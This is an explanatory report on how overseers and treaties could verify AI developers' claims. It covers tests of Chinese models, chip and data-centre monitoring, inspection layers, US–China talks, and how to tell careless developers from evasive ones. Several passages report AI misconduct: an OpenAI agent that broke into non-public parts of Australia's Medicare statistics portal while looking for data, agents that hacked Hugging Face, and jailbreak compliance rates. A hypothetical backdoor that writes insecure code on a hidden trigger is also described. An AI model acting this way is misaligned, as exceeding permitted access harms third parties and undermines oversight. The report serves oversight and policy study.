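In April 2026 the center ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. The model matched American ones released about two months earlier by DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two assessments differed largely because they used different tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of hard science questions, which suggests that it was running the model correctly. The model did much worse on tests that DeepSeek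 hadn't reported, scoring 44% on a private programming test and an estimated 32% on a hacking test, compared with 78% and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

An American agency might favour tests that suit American models, and outsiders can't repeat its private tests. But the agency committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, whereas DeepSeek was free to choose its own.

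Testers can do less before a model's weights are public. Moonshot, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates and covered only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, planned to run its standard tests on Kimi K3 once it had the weights.

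These tests matter more because Chinese developers publish so few safety results of their own. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. It could match published safety results to only 31 models, and only nine of those models had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests without publishing them.

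Outside tests can also check whether a model's safeguards work. NIST found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot later said it had deliberately made its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. Moonshot published the weights in November, so outsiders can test that claim without the company's help. They can also try to train the missing skills back in, so confirming the claim wouldn't show that the model will stay safe.

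More fundamentally, a published model reveals little about unpublished ones, and a military project may never publish anything. Tests can also miss problems in a published model. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. For instance, a model could write insecure code only when a request names a particular government department, and testers who didn't know which department would probably never trigger the behavior.

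### Looking for data centres

Large training runs need a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. The table shows what a 90-day run would need if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Size of training run (operations) | Chips | Power | American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 32,000 | 45 megawatts | about 37,000 |
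| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | about 3,700 |
| 10²⁴ | about 320 | 0.45 megawatts | about 370 |

A new 45-megawatt site usually needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. The equipment for a 0.45-megawatt site could go almost unnoticed in an ordinary office building. A government willing to spend longer on a training run could also use fewer chips at once, and so a smaller site.

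Heat can reveal activity that the operator hasn't disclosed. In 2025 an American environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. The group didn't need xAI's consent, but the images couldn't show what the chips were doing. A foreign group also couldn't have flown the same camera over a Chinese military base.

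Detailed power readings would reveal more, but Kimpson and colleagues' method for recognising training from the rhythm of its power use needs a meter that the operator doesn't control. In a state project, the government may control the data centre, the meter and the electricity company.

### Following the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, recommends focusing on chips rather than hidden data centres. Its *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two main reasons: only a few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places to start counting them, and a government could spread a training run over many modest data centres, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

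Sales records show where chips were supposed to go, but smugglers falsify them. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in violation of US export controls. They said some of the network's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. A Houston businessman and his firm had already pleaded guilty.

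Court cases show how smugglers work, but not how many succeed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the table, 140,000 could do about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and 10,000 could do about 3 × 10²⁵. The uncertainty about smuggling alone is therefore big enough to hide a very large training run.

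Export bans make this problem worse in one way, because smugglers try to avoid leaving the records that legal buyers leave. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, also make AI chips, and foreigners don't have the sales records for them. A count based on Nvidia's exports will become less useful as Chinese production grows.

### Spies and defectors

Intelligence agencies can look for what satellites and customs records miss, such as an order to hide a model or the purpose of a building, but they sometimes find it very late. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Western governments understood how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

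Intelligence is also hard to share. An agency that publishes an intercepted message may lose its source, and other countries have little reason to accept a summary from a rival. The House Homeland Security Committee put some of its material on Chinese AI in a classified annex. Members of Congress with clearance can assess that evidence, but a foreign government can't use it to check the committee's claims.

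### Six ways to check a willing state

A treaty could let inspectors inside a state-backed developer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors, including Brundage, describes six layers of checks that states could build. The layers are meant to detect violations that take thousands of AI chips and several months, even when a state is determined to hide them. Each layer should be able to verify an agreement on its own once fully developed, but none is at that point yet.

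| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of its work for confidential analysis | The manufacturer may have built in a secret way to falsify it | Some features are common, but not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development |
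| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and secure computers check whether the declared work explains it | The state may design work that imitates the expected pattern | Needs sensors and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff say | Accomplices may lie well | Could start soon |
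| National intelligence | Each state uses its own human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other states can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

The two layers that use equipment outside the chip depend on computers that both states trust. Suppose China declares that a data centre spent March training a weather model. A network tap records samples of the data passing between the chips and locks the recording so that neither side can alter it. Inspectors then load the declared program into a small cluster that Chinese and American guards watch together. The cluster repeats part of the training and compares the result with the recording. If they don't match, the data centre was doing something else. Chinese officials know that nobody can carry their program away, and the Americans know that nobody has faked the comparison.

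Building that cluster is difficult because each side will suspect the other of tampering with the hardware. In July 2025, for example, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A Chinese inspector would have similar doubts about an American chip that attested to its own integrity.

Several layers provide more security than one only if the same trick doesn't defeat them all. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and worked independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. But a state that trains its staff to lie and threatens their families may defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes. Informants can also face severe punishment. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, told a British newspaper about his country's secret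 nuclear weapons work. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

### What inspectors could use now

According to MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Interviews and whistleblower programmes also need little new technology. Most of the other methods in the report need years of research, though physical access to the data centre can often substitute for them.

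One of the more advanced ideas is to verify where chips are. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies in five milliseconds can't be much more than 500 km of cable away. In 2025 Nvidia built optional software that can estimate a chip's location. It helps an honest owner find missing chips, but a government could leave it off. The government could also try to extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, then answer from somewhere else.

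A "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" is a secure processor beside an AI chip that can save copies of the chip's memory, restrict which other chips it can communicate with, or destroy the chip if someone opens the case. MIRI thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. They could add this version to existing chips, which matters because countries already have millions of them.

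Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions, because that involves sending short pieces of text, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups to train a large model, because that involves exchanging far more data. MIRI thinks this would need only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody added a faster cable.

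In 2026 researchers made progress on several parts of the problem: the double-blind trial of Google's Gemini, the work on recognising training from power readings, and the tests on forged training records. A government with thousands of engineers would be a much harder opponent than any these methods have been tested against.

### A draft agreement with two sets of inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that combines many of these methods. Scher and colleagues, all at MIRI, think superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took an estimated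 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training a similar model by the same method.

Under the limit, no one could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone evading the limit could reach 10²⁴ in 90 days by linking 20 such groups of chips, though slow connections would leave the chips idle some of the time. The limit therefore works only if inspectors also look for linked groups.

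Under the draft, police and other law-enforcement agencies would search for chips inside their own country, where they have legal powers to enter buildings and demand records. Intelligence agencies would also search, including in other countries. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, but the United States and China could each do their own checks, so neither would have to trust a joint result. Checks by another country make sense when the developer may be the state itself, because the domestic police might be helping to hide the chips.

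The plan also relies on challenge inspections, in which one country requests an inspection at any site it chooses in another. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed these since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 28 years. Governments may fear that an unsuccessful search would embarrass them or provoke a search in return. An unused right to inspect provides little evidence, so an AI treaty would do better to require several short-notice visits every year.

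Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice some useful AI, give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist. The countries involved would have to keep lowering the treaty's limit as training methods improve.

### What AAL-4 would require

An audit at AAL-4, the highest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, has to withstand the tampering and collusion that an AAL-3 audit could miss. A government could have the resources for both.

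The unannounced inspections and whistleblower rewards that AAL-4 adds would help, but without hardware that both sides trust, an overseer can't rule out the most sophisticated tampering. Nobody appears to have carried out an AAL-4 audit. Even AAL-3 depends on a company opening its internal messages and records, which a government may refuse to let any foreigner see. For a secret project at home, inspectors with security clearances could do much of the same work without a treaty, but they would still need legal protection from the officials they inspected.

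### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

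The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

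The reported commitments give neither country a right to inspect anything, and no published text appears to provide for verification. The promise about military decisions would be especially hard to check, since an army could show inspectors a system that waits for a human's approval, then remove that step in wartime.

The incident channel could be more useful. If China reported that one of its models had escaped a test environment, American officials could compare the report with their own intelligence. Over several incidents, they would learn whether China's reports were usually true. They would learn less about whether China was reporting everything, because they couldn't count incidents that China didn't report and their own agencies didn't detect.

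### Would partial evidence be enough for a deal?

Sceptics doubt that any AI treaty could work, because a government can hide small sites and a copied model fits on a disk. They also argue that no great power would let foreigners into its most valuable laboratories. Iran's refusal to readmit nuclear inspectors to its bombed sites shows that a government can keep inspectors out even when they have a legal right of access.

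Governments also have reason to suspect inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government. The inspectors had already left the country, and their agency never returned. An AI inspector could do more damage, since stealing one set of weights might give a rival the results of years of work. Limiting inspectors to counting chips and reading power meters would reduce this risk, but they would then learn much less about the models.

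Treaty verification doesn't have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, argued in 1988 that verification was effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. A hidden missile or two didn't matter much when each side had thousands. Likewise, a secret group of 300 chips matters little if a dangerous model requires 30,000, and a site with 30,000 chips is hard to build in secret.

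Partial evidence is more useful when combined. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that China is secretly running a banned training project of that size. If satellites, chip records and intelligence would together expose such a project 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 15% (0.12 divided by 0.82). If inspections raised the detection rate to 90%, finding nothing would lower the chance of a secret project from 30% to about 4%. Either figure could be low enough for a limited deal, depending on what the United States would lose if it were wrong.

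The sceptics' case becomes stronger as training requires fewer chips. If better methods made it possible to train a model that could cause a catastrophe with only 300 chips, a violation that small would be significant by Nitze's standard, and satellites would be of little use. Inspectors would have to account for almost every chip, which would require far more access than either government has offered.

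A modest agreement could start with large data centres. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them. The United States and China could make a similar promise about data centres, exchange lists of the biggest ones, and let inspectors count the chips at a few chosen at random. None of this needs new technology or access to a model's weights. The agreement would provide fairly good evidence about very large training runs, much less about small ones, and almost none about whether a declared model is safe.

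## How can an overseer tell which class a developer is in?

An evasive firm that is good at deception looks like an honest one. It answers letters promptly and gives inspectors tidy records. A careless firm with missing logs and contradictory dates may make a much worse impression. A firm's intentions can also change. It may have no plan to deceive anyone until its new model fails the last test before launch, so classifying it partly means predicting what it would do under pressure.

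An overseer can avoid having to tell which class a developer is in by assuming the worst of every developer. Otherwise, it can start gently and get stricter when a developer behaves badly, sort developers by facts such as who owns them, or offer a deal that only honest developers would want.

### The cost of guessing wrong

Suppose an overseer is responsible for 100 developers, of which 90 are honest (some careful, some careless) and ten are evasive. Its sorting method flags 17 firms, of which eight are evasive and nine are honest. Suppose also that deep inspection of an honest firm wastes $20 million in fees, staff time and delayed launches, and that an evasive firm that escapes deep inspection does $500 million of damage on average.

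| Policy | Honest firms treated as evasive | Evasive firms treated as honest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 0 | 10 | $5 billion |
| Sort them | 9 | 2 | $1.18 billion |
| Suspect everyone | 90 | 0 | $1.8 billion |

Sorting is cheapest with these numbers, but if each missed evader did more than about $810 million of damage, suspecting everyone would be cheaper. The table favors deep inspection by assuming it always works.

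Suspecting every developer has other advantages. No firm can complain of being singled out, and a firm gains nothing by pretending to be trustworthy. The IAEA takes roughly this approach to states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. But an overseer can't sensibly treat every developer as state-backed, because it would have to ignore court orders and testimony that work well against ordinary companies.

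Suspicion can also make honest people less cooperative. In the late 1990s the Australian Taxation Office decided that about 42,000 people had invested in illegitimate tax schemes, and sent them bills for back taxes, interest and penalties. Many said they had simply trusted their financial advisers. Kristina Murphy, who studied the case, found that treating them as deliberate cheats had bred resistance. By mid-2001 about half were still refusing to pay. A developer that feels wrongly accused could respond similarly, by sending every question to its lawyers and volunteering nothing.

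### Starting gently

The best-known alternative comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and escalate only if a firm doesn't cooperate. They drew the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there. The levels above it are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and its permanent loss. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

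Under this approach the regulator doesn't need to know a firm's motives at the start, because the firm's responses reveal something about them. A careless firm fixes the fault after a conversation, while a calculating one complies once the penalties are large enough. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that persuasion works better when everyone knows the regulator could do something drastic. The EU's AI Office can escalate in much this way, from informal questions up to withdrawing a model from the market. The American state laws lack the most drastic step, because developers don't need a licence that officials could suspend.

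In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued that escalating step by step may not suit catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to start with some of its toughest measures. They also pointed out that regulators can misread why a firm is failing to comply.

A more basic difficulty for AI is that an overseer can escalate only after it notices something wrong. An overseer that re-runs 58 of a developer's 1,000 test records each year has about a 6% chance of finding a single falsified one. If the developer falsifies one record every year, the overseer will wait 17 years on average for its first reason to escalate, and until then the developer's compliance record will look clean.

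An overseer can reduce this problem by choosing a few developers at random for deep inspection every year, however well they have behaved. The US tax authority audits a random sample of returns, partly to learn what its usual method of picking suspicious ones misses. Random inspections would similarly show the overseer how often it misjudged developers, although with so few developers it would take years to learn much.

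### Sorting by facts, and the AI Diffusion Rule

Auditors who assess the risk of fraud look for pressure to cheat, an opportunity to cheat, and an attitude that lets people justify it to themselves. An outsider can observe some of the pressure and opportunity. A developer that is about to sell shares, needs one more good test result and keeps the only copy of its logs has more reason and more opportunity to cheat than one to which none of this applies. But nearly every frontier developer is short of time and competing for investors, so pressure alone won't distinguish them. Ownership is easier to establish but can also mislead. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but American courts can still order Intel to produce documents.

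The United States tried sorting by country in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited who could buy advanced AI chips.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies | Britain, Japan, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
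| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, apart from exceptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Iran, Russia | Practically none |

The rule began with a company's country but gave some companies a way to earn better treatment. A buyer in the middle group could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without using any of its country's allowance. A government could double that allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A company based in a middle-group country could apply for a special status that let it buy about 320,000 chips over two years, if it met strict security requirements.

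The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Nvidia and other chip companies had campaigned against it. EU officials had also complained that it put ten EU members in the top group and the other 17 in the middle one, despite their single market.

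The rule was meant to keep chips from rival governments, so it shouldn't be judged as a test of developers' honesty. But country was a rough guide even for that purpose. The Houston businessman who pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips to China was working from the United States, the most trusted country under the rule. A developer's country helps an AI overseer predict whether a court order will work there, but it is almost no help in telling a careless firm from a lying one.

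### Letting firms sort themselves

Customs officers can't open every container, so many countries run trusted-trader schemes. In the American scheme, which began in 2001, importers document their supply-chain security and let officials visit to check it. In return, customs officers examine their cargo less often. Smugglers could apply too, but they would have to show officials how their goods travel.

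An AI overseer could offer a similar trade. A developer would give it permanent access to compute logs and let it interview any employee. In return, the overseer would require less routine paperwork and review new models faster. Suppose these benefits are worth $10 million a year to a developer, and providing the access costs $3 million. An honest firm gains $7 million by joining. If the extra access raises the risk of exposure by 50 percentage points for a firm with something to hide, and exposure would cost it $100 million, joining costs that firm another $50 million on average, so it stays out.

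This works only if the access is deep enough. If the access raised the risk of exposure by only five percentage points, that added risk would cost the evasive firm $5 million on average, and the firm would still be $2 million better off. The firm would then get lighter checks and a certificate of trustworthiness. The overseer also has to keep checking members. The US workplace safety agency has a scheme that exempts well-run sites from routine inspections, and in 2009 congressional auditors found that some sites had stayed in it after fatal accidents linked to serious safety failings.

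Some honest developers will decline to join because they worry about leaks, and others because their government forbids it. An overseer should therefore apply ordinary checks to firms that decline, and reserve the harshest checks for bad conduct. It also needs to offer firms a reason to join, but American states can't promise faster approval because they don't license models.

### The Medicare breach

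A case in Australia shows how hard it is to judge a developer even after an incident has come to light. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model, which it used only internally, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. OpenAI said in a statement that the model then found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the statement. OpenAI said the model hadn't accessed individual patients' records.

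Australia's government learned of this only in September. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on emails and texts released to parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

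An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the company hadn't notified the government earlier because it hadn't known about the hack (*OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). That explains the first eight weeks but not the 29 days after 12 August. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had then waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it should have spoken up sooner (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

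The table gives an innocent and a guilty reading of the main facts, along with evidence that could help decide between them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press coverage, is the source for the report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mention the breach when he met Australia's acting prime minister.

| Fact | If OpenAI was careless | If OpenAI was concealing | Evidence to ask for |
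|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorded the breach about eight weeks after it happened | Its monitoring was poor | Someone noticed earlier, or avoided looking | Alerts and logs from June and July |
| It waited at least 29 more days to tell the agency | Staff wanted a complete account | Managers hoped to avoid or delay publicity | Internal messages from those 29 days |
| It wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public | The security team used its normal channel for reporting flaws | Someone preferred a channel that ministers wouldn't see | How it notified other organisations |
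| The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but a statement 18 days later said it had retrieved some | The investigation found more | The email played down the breach | When anyone at OpenAI first saw the credentials in the logs |
| Altman met the acting prime minister in September and reportedly didn't mention it | Nobody had told him, or he thought others were handling it | He knew and kept quiet | His briefing notes for the meeting |

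The best evidence against concealment is that OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, which also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called OpenAI constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach became public. But a company that expects a secret to come out may disclose it first to control the story. OpenAI was already reviewing its agents' past activity because some of them had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm, in July.

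The delay is only weak evidence of concealment. Services Australia itself took at least 50 days to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches, according to an audit reported in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. It also took a day and a half to open OpenAI's email, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. Suppose 50% of careless firms and 80% of concealing firms would wait a month to report a breach like this. An overseer who initially put the chance of concealment at 10% should then raise it to only about 15%.

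Comparing this case with others might reveal more. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If most of them waited about a month, a slow procedure would explain Australia's wait. If OpenAI told obscure companies within days and kept governments waiting, someone was probably thinking about press coverage. Of the four Australian bodies whose sites OpenAI listed in its statement, two heard on 10 September, one on 18 September and one on 24 September. OpenAI said the last case hadn't met its thresholds for disclosure, but didn't say in its statement what those thresholds were.

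Even the break-in is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's digest, the news site The Record analyzed archived versions of the portal and found that it may have let any guest request the statistics. OpenAI later said that the model had done much more than request statistics, including running commands on the server. By early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which could show whether it broke in.

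Australia also lacked a specific deadline for reporting such incidents. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the case, published on 24 September, cover what AI firms should have to report and whether existing penalties are adequate. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for reporting cyber incidents slowly or refusing independent checks of their models. Under a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August, OpenAI would have reported almost four weeks late, and a regulator could have acted on that without guessing at anyone's motives.

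An overseer could still respond sensibly while the motive is unknown. It could treat OpenAI as evasive in incident reporting by asking for original logs and dated messages instead of summaries. In other areas, it could keep treating the company as negligent unless those records showed something worse.

### When to escalate

An overseer needs to decide in advance which events would change its treatment of a developer. Otherwise it may excuse conduct by a company it likes and punish the same conduct by one it doesn't. An overseer can document all of the triggers in the table.

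| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer reports its own mistake and hands over the logs | Re-run the affected tests and agree on a correction |
| The same mistake happens again after the correction | Take larger samples and set a deadline |
| The developer misses a reporting deadline, or the overseer hears of an incident from someone else first | Demand original records and check for other unreported incidents |
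| The developer refuses a test and also refuses a secure room or enclave | Treat the test as failed and begin unannounced visits |
| Outside evidence shows that someone altered a record or knowingly made a false statement | Treat the firm as evasive and recheck everything the same people supplied |
| A government blocks an inspection or forbids staff to answer | Plan as for a state-backed developer |

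The overseer's first response is deliberately mild, because developers would learn to hide their mistakes if admitting them led straight to harsher treatment. The overseer also doesn't need to prove intent as a prosecutor would, because it is deciding how closely to scrutinize a developer, not whether to impose criminal punishment.

A developer's class can also change. A new owner may make a dishonest company honest, or a government may take control of a company that used to answer to the courts. The overseer should therefore reassess a firm when its control changes, and each classification should expire after perhaps two years unless renewed. Moving a firm back to lighter checks should take longer than moving it to heavier ones, since an evasive firm can easily behave well for six months. It should also require clean results from deep inspections, because finding no problems under light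 checks would prove little.

### Appeals and politics

A company that the overseer calls evasive may lose customers and investors even if nobody fines it, so it should get written reasons and a quick appeal to someone independent. The deeper checks should continue during the appeal so that a guilty firm can't use the time to destroy evidence. The overseer could keep the label confidential until the appeal ends. Some evidence may come from a whistleblower whom the company could identify if it saw that evidence. British immigration courts handle a similar problem in national security cases by appointing a lawyer with security clearance, who sees the secret evidence and argues against it for the person appealing.

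The case of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, shows why appeals matter. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put Xiaomi on a list of companies linked to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued. The department's case relied largely on the company's investment in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government, which hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received too. In March a federal judge found the decision poorly supported and blocked it, and in May the department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

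Governments can also misuse labels against domestic companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California found that the label was probably illegal retaliation, though an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

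An overseer can make such misuse harder by publishing its triggers in advance, as the IAEA did with its list of state-specific factors, and by keeping the decision away from officials who buy AI or promote the industry. Favouritism is harder to detect, because a company that is treated too leniently won't appeal. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about regulators growing too close to firms, and suggested giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to sue firms themselves. An AI overseer couldn't show such groups a developer's trade secrets, but it could let a few vetted outsiders read its reasons for each classification, including the lenient ones.

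## Should the model's capabilities still set the level of oversight?

Overseers will sometimes misclassify developers, and governments may abuse the labels. A rule that looks only at the model avoids both problems.

### The case for looking at the model

A weak model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, no matter how dishonest its developer is. The possible harm depends on what the system can do. American nuclear rules similarly base a site's protection on the plutonium it holds, not on its operator's character.

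Overseers can also test a model's abilities, for example by asking it to break into a simulated network and counting the steps it completes, but no test shows whether a chief executive would lie about the result. Developers use the same approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and that every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds.

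Most laws use training compute as a stand-in for ability. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that compute correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, is fairly easy to measure and verify, and that using it exempts small developers, who can't afford much of it. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could use the size of a training run to roughly predict what it would produce, which gave them time to prepare.

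Equal treatment is also easier to defend in court. If every model above a numerical threshold carries the same duties, a developer can dispute little except the threshold. A developer that an agency calls evasive can dispute the agency's whole judgement, as Xiaomi did when it won removal from a Pentagon list. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses the related difficulty that American courts no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. But equal treatment has less of an advantage over classifications based on documented conduct, such as a missed deadline, because courts review such facts routinely.

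### A careless firm with a dangerous model

A careless firm with a dangerous model may be a bigger problem than a dishonest firm with a weak one. Suppose a careless firm's safety claim has a 5% chance of being false and a dishonest firm's has a 60% chance. Unless an audit catches it, a false claim leads to $1 billion of damage if the model is weak and $100 billion if it is dangerous. A routine audit catches 80% of a careless firm's false claims but only 10% of a dishonest firm's, while a deep audit catches 90% and 70%, respectively.

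| Developer and model | Expected harm with no audit | With a routine audit | With a deep audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, weak model | $50 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Dishonest, weak model | $600 million | $540 million | $180 million |
| Careless, dangerous model | $5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Dishonest, dangerous model | $60 billion | $54 billion | $18 billion |

With no audit, the careless firm with the dangerous model causes more than eight times as much expected harm as the dishonest firm with the weak one. Other reasonable numbers would often give a similar result, because the chance of a false claim can't exceed 100%, while the damage could range from a few thousand dollars to a pandemic.

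However, a rule based only on the model would audit both dangerous models the same way. Replacing the routine audit with a deep one prevents another $500 million of expected harm at the careless firm and another $36 billion at the dishonest one. If a deep audit costs $20 million, both audits are worth paying for. But if only one team is qualified to do them, the overseer needs to know which firm is more likely to be lying.

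### Do the thresholds catch the right models?

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards a model for good results) as well as the original training run, according to Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds.

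On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some considerably fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

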